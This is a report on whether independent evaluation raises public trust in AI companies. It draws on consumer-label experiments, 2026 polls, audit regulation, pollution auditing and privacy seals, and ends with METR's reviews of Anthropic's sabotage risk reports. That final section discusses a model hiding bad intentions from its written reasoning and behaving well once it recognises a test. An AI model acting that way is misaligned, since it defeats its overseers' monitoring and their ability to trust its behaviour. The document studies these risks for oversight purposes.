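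*A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2024) tested this preference in an experiment with 404 British adults. Each participant considered only one certifier: the government, an NGO, a commercial third party, or the company itself, declaring that it met an industry standard. All participants read that the certifier would check the AI against the same international principles. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they would approve of that certifier for eight uses of AI, from allocating social housing to reading medical scans.

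Average approval was 4.79 for the government as certifier, 4.47 for an NGO, 4.19 for a commercial third party and 4.17 for self-declaration. The government's leads over a commercial third party and self-declaration were statistically significant, but its lead over an NGO was not. Analyzed by field, these differences appeared in health and public safety but not in finance or social policy. The researchers chose Britain because it had the lowest trust in government in Europe, so the government might do even better elsewhere. Approval is not quite the same as trust, though, since someone might approve of the government as certifier and still doubt a product it had certified.

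The two lowest-rated certifiers, a commercial third party and the company itself, received surprisingly similar approval. If people approve of a commercial third party no more than of a company that checks itself, the case for commercial auditing as a source of public trust is much weaker, but the experiment was too small to establish this. With about 100 people per certifier, the margin of error on the difference is roughly half a point either way, nearly as large as the gap between the government and the commercial third party.

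A larger survey experiment, with 3,002 participants and presented at an academic conference, had a different result. People rewarded firms for having audits and valued external audits more than a company's audits of itself. Part of the experiment used a conjoint design, in which people judge descriptions whose features vary at random. This design makes it easy for them to notice who did the auditing. Participants in Blösser and Weihrauch's main study had no other certifier to compare theirs with. In a pilot by the same researchers, where each person judged every certifier, the differences between certifiers were larger.

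People can therefore tell an outside check from an internal one when they see both, but may not think about the difference when they see only one. Real announcements are closer to the second case. Someone reading a system card sees that the company tested its model and that an outside evaluator such as METR also looked at it, but has no card from a company without an outside evaluator to compare it with.

 

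In a 180-person experiment on AI-run job interviews, *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures* found that applicants who considered the certification label itself trustworthy were more likely to think the procedure fair and the employer attractive.

Scharowski and colleagues describe certifiers as "trust surrogates", meaning that a buyer who cannot judge the AI relies on the institution that judged it. The results for seals and job interviews fit this idea, but they don't prove it. People who trust a certifier may be more trusting in general, and would have trusted the AI anyway. To rule that out, researchers would have to randomly vary the certifier's reputation.

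If the idea is right, an evaluator that few people have heard of will add little to public trust at first, however good its work. The label experiments mostly avoid this problem. De Almeida and colleagues told their British participants that the label came from "a foundation specialized in assessing AI trustworthiness" and that a panel of experts had verified the product. Someone who first sees METR's name in an Anthropic document gets no such introduction from a neutral party.

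### Whether people trust the right products

Trust becomes better founded only if people trust good products more than bad ones. An experiment cannot test this if every label shows a pass or if the labelled products are not real. De Almeida and colleagues' participants would have responded the same way if the imaginary auditors had been careless.

The detailed label raised cognitive trust by 0.55 points more than the simple label did, although both stood for the same certification. The extra trust may be reasonable, since a list of requirements shows people what the auditors looked for. But a company could print the same list after a superficial audit. None of the three experiments varied how thorough the audit was, so they cannot show whether people would trust a weak test less than a strong one, as the calculation in the previous section implies they should.

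In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) asked 102 participants, whose average age was 27, to rate a hypothetical smart fridge and a hypothetical voice assistant, first without a label and then with labels showing low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. Trust rose and anxiety fell as the level went up. The evidence that the level affected trust was extremely strong, with a Bayes factor of about 10^44, but this doesn't measure the size of the effect. Participants responded to bad grades as well as good ones, which is a basic requirement for calibrated trust.

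Without any label, participants trusted the products about as much as products with an intermediate grade. This conflicts with the economic argument, described earlier, that buyers assume the worst about firms that stay silent. It also gives a company with a poor product a reason to avoid grading. An AI company that expects a damaging evaluation would have the same reason to avoid one if the public assumes that silent AI companies are about average.

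De Almeida and colleagues asked British participants to rate two products each, and found a small penalty for lacking a label. When the other product had a label, cognitive trust in the unlabelled one fell by 0.30 points and intention to use it fell by 0.29 points. Affective trust did not change reliably. The penalty appeared even though nobody had suggested that the unlabelled product had failed an audit. Scharowski and colleagues point out that buyers cannot distinguish a product that failed an audit from one that nobody has audited, at least while labels are voluntary. A careful small company that can't afford an audit would therefore face the same penalty as a careless one that refused it.

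*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) came closest to separating how much people trust AI from how well they place that trust. Participants worked on three tasks, including spotting deceptive hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems. Some systems were "lemons", economists' term for bad products that buyers cannot tell from good ones. The researchers varied how common the lemons were and what participants could see about each system's quality. Some participants saw nothing, and others saw an accuracy score. One group saw both the accuracy score and a score for the quality of the system's data, which indicated how well the system would cope with new cases.

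Without information about the AI systems, participants used AI too little when bad systems ("lemons") were rare and too much when they were common. Participants who saw accuracy scores avoided lemons at high rates and made better decisions. The benefit was enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though it shrank when most systems were lemons. These participants chose better systems but did not delegate to AI more often overall, so a survey that asked only about average trust would have missed the improvement.

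Even with full information, people relied on AI less than they should have. Participants who saw both scores in a market full of lemons avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than if they had delegated everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may partly explain this. Some distrust of AI would therefore probably remain even after a perfect evaluation.

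The scores in this experiment were true by design and easy to use, and participants could learn from the outcome of each round. People get no such feedback on a claim that a model cannot help build a biological weapon. *Certified But Imperfect*, OwnYourAI's summary of an online study with 644 participants, suggests that this feedback matters. Participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. A certificate made them more trusting and less vigilant at first, but its influence faded once they had seen how reliable the system was. Ordinary use would not correct a misleading certificate about catastrophic risks in this way, because a person could use a chatbot every day for years without learning what it would do for a terrorist.

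People may also pay more attention to the existence of a check than to its result. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues found in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* that how officials conducted an election audit mattered much more to Americans than what the audit found, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors. In Britain, Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance* found that most people neither want nor need detailed information to trust an AI system, and rely instead on shortcuts such as certification. Relying on shortcuts saves effort and works well if the certifier is good, but it also means that most people would miss the caveats in an evaluator's report.

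### The distance from these experiments to frontier AI

The label experiments used hypothetical products, so participants risked nothing by trusting them. Someone who imagined applying for a job through MyJob, for example, could not lose a job or personal data. Scharowski and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people behave in such scenarios much as they do in real life, but the stakes in a frontier safety claim are unusually hard to imagine.

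Participants also saw each label only once, usually for a few minutes. A new label may attract attention that a familiar one doesn't, or it may have more effect as people learn to recognise it. One of the Swiss interviewees thought the label could have an impact if many companies used it, while another complained that organic food already had so many labels that shoppers could hardly tell them apart. The long record of seals and inspections in other industries is better evidence of how a label's effect changes over time than any 15-minute experiment.

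The labels also covered different dangers. The Swiss interviewees worried mostly about their data, which the label addressed directly. Even so, only 55% of survey participants agreed that it dealt with their concerns about AI, and some interviewees warned that a label without any measure of accuracy could lead to "blind trust". Some of the label's terms were also unclear. Of the 12 interviewees, 11 had in mind roughly what the label's criteria covered for security, but only two did for "fair user interaction". People would probably misunderstand a phrase such as "low risk from misalignment" more often.

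A buyer who distrusts a hiring tool or a fridge can often avoid it, but citizens cannot avoid the risks of a frontier model by declining to use it. Intention to use, which most of these experiments measured alongside trust, is therefore a poor guide to how outside evaluation would affect citizens. Citizens might instead show their trust by voting for lighter regulation or accepting a data centre nearby, but neither Scharowski and colleagues nor de Almeida and colleagues measured anything of that kind.

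Finally, outside evaluators of frontier models rarely give a simple pass, and METR attached caveats to its work for both OpenAI and Anthropic. A logo can't include caveats, so the label experiments show how people respond to a clear endorsement, not to an evaluator's report. A clear endorsement may be close to what people take away from a headline or a company's summary.

### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

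Pollsters do ask about the companies that build AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a national survey of American adults, released on September 30 after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents. The table gives its main results, with questions worded much as they are in the university's release.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none at all 45% |
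| Requiring companies to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development" | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Importance of the United States establishing guardrails for AI systems | Very important 74%, somewhat 17%, not so important 3%, not important at all 4% |
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not concerned at all 11% |
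| Effect of AI on their day-to-day lives | More harm than good 53%, more good than harm 34% |

30% of respondents said AI companies in the US should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% said they should slow down development.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, based on a nationally representative survey of 2,000 US adults, also found that the public very strongly favours monitoring and oversight of the most powerful AI systems. Support for oversight by industry bodies seems weaker. When Just Capital (2026), which studies what the public expects of companies, asked 1,000 US adults in August 2026 who should oversee AI, only 11% chose an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress. This figure is less certain than one from a probability sample because the survey used a non-random online sample.

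Support for independent standards in the Quinnipiac poll isn't necessarily support for outside evaluators, although many respondents probably had both in mind. An independent standard is a rule that the company did not write, and a company could test itself against one without letting anybody in, which Blösser and Weihrauch called self-declaration. The 86% is more impressive because Quinnipiac mentioned slower development in the question, and people often support a safety rule until they hear its drawbacks. But Quinnipiac did not mention other possible drawbacks, such as higher prices or losing ground to China.

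Trust in company leaders is also different from trust in a safety claim. A person might dislike Sam Altman and still believe OpenAI's test results. The term "AI companies" includes both frontier developers and firms that sell chatbots to small businesses, so respondents may have had different companies in mind.

### Why wanting checks is not evidence that checks raise trust

If 74% of people have little or no trust in AI leaders and 86% want independent standards, at least 60% must hold both views (74 + 86 − 100). This overlap doesn't show that these people need outside evaluation before they can trust the companies, because other explanations fit the figures equally well.

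Some people may want standards because they expect companies to fail them. The 30% who would halt development until somebody can evaluate its safety may be hoping for an evaluation that keeps the halt in place. Others may want standards as protection against companies they don't trust and don't expect to trust later. An evaluation could make companies safer, as these people want, without changing their opinion of the companies. News of an evaluation could even lower trust if it drew attention to dangers that people had not considered.

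People can want AI systems to be checked even when the checks have little or no effect on their trust. Wischnewski and colleagues' participants wanted verification of the AI system more than anything else a seal could offer, yet they understood verification seals least. The seals generally left their trust unchanged. In the Swiss survey, 81% preferred AI with a label and 71% said they would be more likely to accept a labelled system's decision, but average trust rose by only 7 to 9 points out of 100.

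Changes in opinion over time don't show whether external evaluation affects trust either. Quinnipiac had also asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good, and the answers had barely changed by September. METR published assessments of new OpenAI and Anthropic models between the two polls, but most respondents had probably never heard of them, and the news about rogue agents could have offset any reassurance they gave.

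Asking people whether they support a policy is easier than measuring how it affects them. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), for instance, asked 1,690 adults in June whether companies should have to "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems". To find out whether disclosure raises trust, a researcher would have to show some respondents safety test results and compare their answers with those of people who had not seen them.

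None of these poll questions, and none of the label experiments described above, measured belief in a real safety claim from a frontier company with and without an outside evaluation. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could show everybody the same claim from a system card and assign people at random to one of four versions:

- the claim alone
- the claim with an outside evaluator's agreement
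- the claim with the evaluator's agreement and a plain account of its limits, such as ten days of access and the company's right to remove material
- the claim with the evaluator's disagreement

Comparing responses to the claim alone with responses to the claim plus the evaluator's agreement would show whether outside evaluation raises trust. The other two versions would show whether people adjust their trust to what the evaluator could see and what it found. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two versions, the researchers would need about 390 people per version, or roughly 1,600 in all, slightly fewer than Verasight polled in June. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about four times as many people, and the effect for a little-known evaluator could easily be that small.

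## Inspectors, auditors and trust seals in other industries

Economists have measured the effects of outside checks in other industries, where people have money at stake and researchers can sometimes find out the truth afterwards. Four especially useful studies cover financial audits in the United States, foreign auditors of US-listed companies, pollution audits in India, and privacy seals on websites. The study of American audits measured trust, while the other three measured how good the checks were, which the experiments with AI labels could not do. None of the four involved AI, so their results apply to frontier AI companies only as far as the settings are similar.

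### Investors' reactions to earnings news

Companies listed in the United States must have an auditor check their accounts. Until 2003, only other auditors checked the auditors' work, through a peer review system that the profession funded. After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which can fine audit firms and decide who may audit listed companies. Its inspectors make annual visits to firms with more than 100 listed clients and visit smaller firms every three years. They re-examine a sample of each firm's audits and review its quality controls. This regime did not require companies to publish any new financial information, so any change in investors' trust had to come from the checking of auditors.

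Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied whether investors believed companies' earnings more once the inspections began. They used a behavioural measure called the earnings response coefficient, which compares how far a company's share price moves in the three days around an earnings announcement with the size of the surprise. The surprise is the gap between reported earnings per share and analysts' median forecast. Investors who suspect the accounts are wrong will react less to a surprise, good or bad. If the same surprise moves the price further than before, investors probably trust the reported earnings more.

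In a simple model, true surprises vary across companies with variance V, and errors in the accounts add variance E. A rational investor who sees a reported surprise s should expect a true surprise of s × V / (V + E). This is the whole reported surprise if the accounts are perfect (E = 0), and half of it if E equals V.

This measure also makes it easier to time the effect of inspections. A share price can rise as soon as investors expect better audits, perhaps years before the audits happen. But investors can't react more strongly to better-audited earnings until a company announces some, so researchers can look for a change after the inspections themselves.

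Gipper and colleagues compared 4,289 companies that had large American auditors with 579 foreign companies whose shares traded in the United States but whose auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting. Before the inspections, an earnings surprise of 1% moved the share price of the American-audited companies by 3.7%. Afterwards it moved the price by about 4.4%, an increase of 19.5% after allowing for changes in the comparison group. In the simple model, investors can believe at most the whole of a surprise. If nothing else about their reactions changed, they must have been discounting surprises by at least 16% before the inspections (1 − 1/1.195).

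The researchers could not reliably detect the increase when inspectors finished their first, limited visits around the end of 2003, and it was clearest after the first full inspections. A separate comparison used only companies with small auditors, whose first PCAOB inspections were spread over three years. The reaction to a 1% surprise rose to about 4.7%, or 28% above the same starting point. This estimate is less certain because it rests on only 1,338 annual results and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies. Trading around the release of annual reports also rose, by 14.6%, among clients of the large auditors.

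The law that created the PCAOB contained other reforms that could have produced the same pattern. The most obvious is a requirement for auditors to report on companies' internal financial controls, but the increase was, if anything, larger among companies without such a report. The increase was also not concentrated among former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, although those companies had the most reason to reassure investors. Gipper and colleagues still can't rule out that the reforms worked together. Two of the researchers had held positions at the PCAOB, though it did not fund the study.

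Trust rose even though the inspectors criticised the quality controls of all four of the largest audit firms in their limited inspections of 2003. Gipper and colleagues expect that merely revealing such faults would lower trust. They think the inspections raised it because the firms also had to correct the faults, and investors could learn of this from the inspection reports, the firms' replies and the press. A frontier AI company might likewise gain more trust from an outside report that lists problems and confirms they were fixed than from one that lists no problems.

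The PCAOB inspects auditors, not the companies they audit. The AI equivalent would be a public body that re-examined a sample of the evaluations by METR or Apollo Research. This is a different reform from giving those evaluators more access to models, but it could still help when details of the evaluations are kept secret. PCAOB reports do not identify the audits that inspectors examined, and investors seem to have found the reports useful anyway.

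Other features of financial auditing are harder to reproduce. Auditors follow detailed standards shared across the profession, and thousands of companies report earnings in the same units every year. Investors can compare each figure with a forecast and with the company's later results. Only a handful of companies claim that a model poses little risk of catastrophe, these claims have no common unit, and later events rarely show whether they were right. The people reacting in this study were also trading shares, often professionally, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how citizens who have never read an evaluator's report would react.

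The study followed investors for about two years after the inspections began, so it does not show what happens if inspectors later become more lenient. The CLS Blue Sky Blog commentary *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that the PCAOB has become less assertive under new leadership and may be under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms. This is only a suspicion, but if it is correct, investors could continue to trust audits for some time because of the work of earlier, stricter inspectors.

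### Countries that kept the inspectors out

A stronger reaction to earnings shows that investors trusted the accounts more, but not that the accounts had improved. Better evidence on whether accounts improved comes from abroad. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every auditor, American or foreign, of a company registered with the American securities regulator, but some governments refused to let it in. InsuranceNewsNet's *PCAOB International Inspections* names China and certain European countries, and attributes the refusals to conflicts of law and concerns about sovereignty.

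*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that PCAOB inspectors could inspect with those they could not. Both groups audited companies registered in the United States and differed mainly in whether inspectors had access to them. Of the four studies, this one therefore comes closest to testing what happens when an outsider gains access and little else changes.

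Auditors open to inspection did better on three measures:

- They gave more going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not be able to stay in business.
- They reported more material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in a company's financial controls.
- Their clients showed less earnings management, the practice of adjusting accounts to produce a desired profit.

Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups of auditors before the inspections began, so the inspectors had not simply gained access to the better ones. The pattern appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator, so a local regulator doesn't seem to have made the foreign inspectors unnecessary.

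However, governments did not grant access at random. A country that let inspectors in may have been tightening its business law in other ways at the same time, and Lamoreaux describes the result as an association. The going-concern measure is also doubtful. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, compared such public measures with the PCAOB's records of faulty audits. Several of the measures did indicate quality, but audits with going-concern opinions had more faults. Some auditors may treat the warning as a disclaimer that protects them if their work turns out to be poor.

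On two of Lamoreaux's three measures, investors in companies with inspectable auditors received more bad news, in the form of warnings and reported weaknesses. Someone who judged the inspections by how reassuring the audit reports were would have concluded that the inspections had failed. AI evaluations could be misread in the same way. If evaluators with deeper access publish more adverse findings, the companies that grant that access may look less safe than those that don't, at least to readers who overlook the difference in access.

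Inspections also seem to have improved work that the inspectors had no mandate to examine. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied clients in 55 countries whose shares did not trade in the United States but whose auditors had registered with the PCAOB. Audit quality for these clients improved after an auditor's first inspection, by more than the threat of inspection alone could explain. An audit firm can apply improved procedures to all its clients. An AI company could also use better testing methods from a model that outsiders examined on one they never saw, although a new model may pose dangers that the old methods miss.

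Investors appear to have noticed the difference access made. *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors* cites two studies (2017 and 2021) in which PCAOB inspection of foreign auditors raised investors' confidence in companies' accounts. Financial auditing therefore has evidence that access improved the checks and separate evidence that it raised trust. Nobody has comparable evidence on both points for frontier AI.

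French and Chinese auditors did not choose whether to admit the PCAOB, so the lack of inspection revealed little about their work. Anthropic, by contrast, chose not to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Because AI companies can choose, those that admit evaluators may differ from those that refuse in more than access, which would confound a comparison between them. A cleaner test would need access to vary for reasons outside the companies' control, such as a legal requirement in one country but not another. Even then, there would be only a few companies to compare, whereas 911 foreign audit firms had registered with the PCAOB by the end of 2012.

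### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with plenty of access may still write a false report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have had to hire private environmental auditors since 1996. The auditors visit each plant three times a year to sample its wastewater and the smoke from its boilers, and they send their readings to the state regulator. Because they can measure the pollution themselves, they have more direct access to it than most evaluators of frontier AI have to the dangers they study.

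Auditors needed scientific qualifications, had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average ($480 at the time), while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

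Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) checked auditors' reports by sending engineers from independent colleges to repeat the readings. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings showed a plant complying when it was not.

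The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half to a reformed system with four changes.

| Change | Usual system | Reformed system | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The plant picks its auditor | The researchers assign an auditor at random | Auditors win no business by being lenient, and plants can't replace a strict one |
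| Payment | The plant pays a fee that it negotiates | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees | The fee covers real measurements and doesn't depend on the result |
| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | Engineers repeat 20% of readings, unannounced | Auditors who invent readings risk discovery |
| Accuracy pay (second year only) | None | The most accurate half of auditors get 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000 | Auditors earn more by being right |

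The reformed system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. False reports essentially disappeared for air pollutants and fell by about 60% for water pollutants. Some distortion remained, since auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' repeat checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the reformed system than at other plants, so the reform can't have worked only by attracting more honest auditors.

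About six months after the last audit, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That average depends on a few extremely dirty plants, and capping the highest 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This pattern probably arose because the dirtiest plants had the most reason to fear accurate reports. The regulator threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution exceeded it by less than half.

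Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Some evidence suggests that accuracy pay helped. Reported pollution in the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the usual system, at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But all the reformed plants moved to the new pay at once, so another change at that time could have caused the rise. The evidence on repeat checks is weaker. Audit firms seem to have reported more accurately at ordinary plants where engineers had recently rechecked one of their readings. The data don't separate the effects of random assignment and central payment.

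The changes also probably depend on one another. An auditor whom nobody checks can keep a higher fee and still invent the readings. Random assignment would help little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, and repeat checks would help less if plants could still choose lenient auditors. The study therefore gives limited support to proposals that would change only how AI evaluators are paid.

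The researchers did not survey trust in the audits before and after the reform. But regulators, auditors and plants had all told them beforehand that the usual reports were unreliable, and the regulator's staff gave the reports little more than a formal review. This low trust was deserved, so persuading the regulator to believe the old reports would have made its trust less accurate.

The same conflict of interest exists in frontier AI, because evaluators have a reason to avoid offending a company that decides whether to admit them and invite them back. AI companies are not unusual in choosing their own evaluators. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the client hires the auditor directly. A well-known evaluator also has a reputation to protect, and Duflo and colleagues think such reputations are worth more in markets with few auditors. But they add that reputation has not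 been enough to keep American financial audits reliable without a regulator.

The reform would be harder to copy in frontier AI, which has only a handful of companies and few evaluators with the necessary skills to assign by lottery. In its first year, the experiment had 42 audit firms available for 473 plants. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive.

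Repeat checks may be the easiest part to adopt. A second team could rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests if the company kept the same version of the model available, as Charnock and colleagues want. This would catch invented or careless results, but it could not show whether the evaluator had drawn the right conclusion from them. Paying evaluators for accuracy has the same difficulty, because there is no agreed measurement of catastrophic risk on which to base a bonus, while the engineers in Gujarat could compare two readings of the same chimney. Accurate reports would also have less influence on a company that faced no penalty for a bad one than on a plant in Gujarat, where the regulator could cut off the electricity.

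### Seals that attract the wrong applicants

The value of voluntary certification depends partly on who applies. A dubious company may gain a lot from a seal, while a famous and honest one may gain little because people already trust it. If the certifier looks closely, the dubious company will probably fail and may not bother to apply. If the certifier mostly accepts what applicants say about themselves, the dubious company can get the seal by paying the fee. The seal may then go mainly to the companies that deserve it least, which economists call adverse selection. In the theory of disclosure described earlier, by contrast, the best firms come forward first, but only because they can prove their quality.

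Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this idea on websites. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier at the time, charged sites up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal and relied largely on the sites' own accounts of their practices. It earned fees only from sites it certified.

A seal should raise a reader's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. To check whether they were, Edelman judged sites' trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs each site offered and scanned them for spyware.

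Of roughly half a million popular sites, 924 had a TRUSTe seal. SiteAdvisor rated 50 of these (5.4%) as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for each site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites carried the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones, a ratio of about 2.24 to 1. A reader who knew this record and was 70% confident in a company should have become only 51% confident on learning that it had the seal (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 2.24)). Many people probably became more confident instead. TRUSTe advertised that its seal increased registrations, and hundreds of sites renewed it every year.

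Edelman suggests that a seal like this can survive because some users may never learn that it is worthless and others may learn slowly. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, which gave the seal a good name that later members could exploit. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's standards, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. Edelman had no record of the sites' earlier conduct, so he had to assume that it had not changed.

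BBBOnLine, a stricter certifier, did better. It examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local business association and have a satisfactory complaints record. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample (1%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites, though with so few sites the difference could be due to chance. The vetting was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these seals, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

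TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal, that every successful applicant had to make changes first, and that one of the four untrustworthy members Edelman had named was on its list only because of a database error. It also said that SiteAdvisor tended to err on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His headline figure is 5.4%, but the rate for TRUSTe's full membership is 3.4%, which is closer to the 2.5% for uncertified sites, although the two samples are not strictly comparable.

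Part of the disagreement is about what the seal meant. TRUSTe certified that a site followed its stated privacy policy, which a site could do while sending its users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman argues that ordinary users took the seal as a sign of generally good business practice. Readers could similarly mistake METR's agreement with one part of an AI company's risk report for approval of the whole company.

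Adverse selection would probably take a different form in frontier AI. There are too few companies for a dubious newcomer to hide among hundreds of members, and the most prominent companies already invite outside testing. The greater danger is that a company chooses what to have tested, either by submitting the model it expects to pass or by favouring an evaluator whose methods are unlikely to find the problem it is worried about. If evaluators competed for this work, the companies with the most to hide might choose whichever evaluator had the easiest tests.

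A lax AI evaluator might keep its good name for longer than TRUSTe did, because the resulting errors would be harder to count than junk mail was for SiteAdvisor. BBBOnLine's main weakness was that its detailed reviews could not keep up with the number of websites. This matters much less for frontier AI, where a thorough evaluator would have only a few companies to examine.

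## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, October 2025 to May 2026

An outsider can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions about catastrophic risk from AI, though nobody can measure that risk a second time, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution. METR did such a check for Anthropic three times between October 2025 and May 2026. Each time it accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but criticised the reasoning, most sharply in May. Nearly all the evidence about these reviews comes from METR and Anthropic.

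### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice for commitments that would apply once its models became more capable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". An internal Anthropic team and METR each reviewed the argument.

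METR began on August 20. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received:

- the full report, alongside the version with Anthropic's planned redactions
- a draft of the internal team's review
- sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed its threshold for autonomy
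- written and spoken answers to follow-up questions on five subjects, such as how Anthropic checked the accuracy of its monitoring
- permission to talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of the model

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions the assessment depended on, for example that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, and planned to interview employees who had not yet seen them, in case the company had misrepresented something. METR completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency.

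The checklist led to the most important correction. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning, and Anthropic was relying on that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report. Bowman and colleagues say the work with both review teams also supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models. Readers of the public report could not have found the mistake, because only Anthropic could check this fact about its training.

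METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates real doubt about a claim but doesn't overturn the report's key conclusion, and "critical" if it would probably change that conclusion. A draft of the October review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 and 9, some of them new, after Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier ones. METR still thought Opus 4 might conceal simple bad intentions without writing them down, and might behave well in tests because it recognised that it was being tested. These doubts slightly lowered METR's confidence, but it considered the model too limited to pose much risk. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews and published without waiting for a consensus.

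METR also checked the redactions and found them small, clearly marked and justified. It persuaded Anthropic to tell readers more about one redaction, which covered an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR saw the estimate but could not directly verify it.

When METR announced the review, it warned that it had assumed good faith behind many of Anthropic's answers, and that its methods would not withstand a company trying to game the process. With the checklist, for example, a company with something to hide could have repeated its first answer about training, and METR had only one interview to catch it. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew about a false answer and would admit it, a single interview would miss it 90% of the time, and ten interviews would still miss it 35% of the time (0.9^10).

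Readers on AI safety forums mostly welcomed the pilot, and some thought interviews with staff could settle the worry that companies lie about their tests. Others expected the process to give a fairly accurate picture as long as nobody lied outright, but were less sure it would work once the risks were large and the company had more reason to pick a friendly reviewer.

### A survey of 16 employees

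When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company's tests of automated research had nearly stopped being useful. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on one internal set of research tasks would rule out a model matching an entry-level researcher. Its *Risk Report* (2026) shows Opus 4.6 scoring 0.613. On another set, the model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher.

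In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to this use of a staff survey, although he thought every other company's system was worse. Anthropic itself wanted to avoid relying on such "difficult and subjective assessments" to comply with its own policy, so it had promised in the model's system card to write a sabotage report for each model more capable than Opus 4.5.

One of the two major objections in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, is that the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 also used the same survey as its main evidence for a limit on what the model could do by itself. METR did not think that such a survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities.

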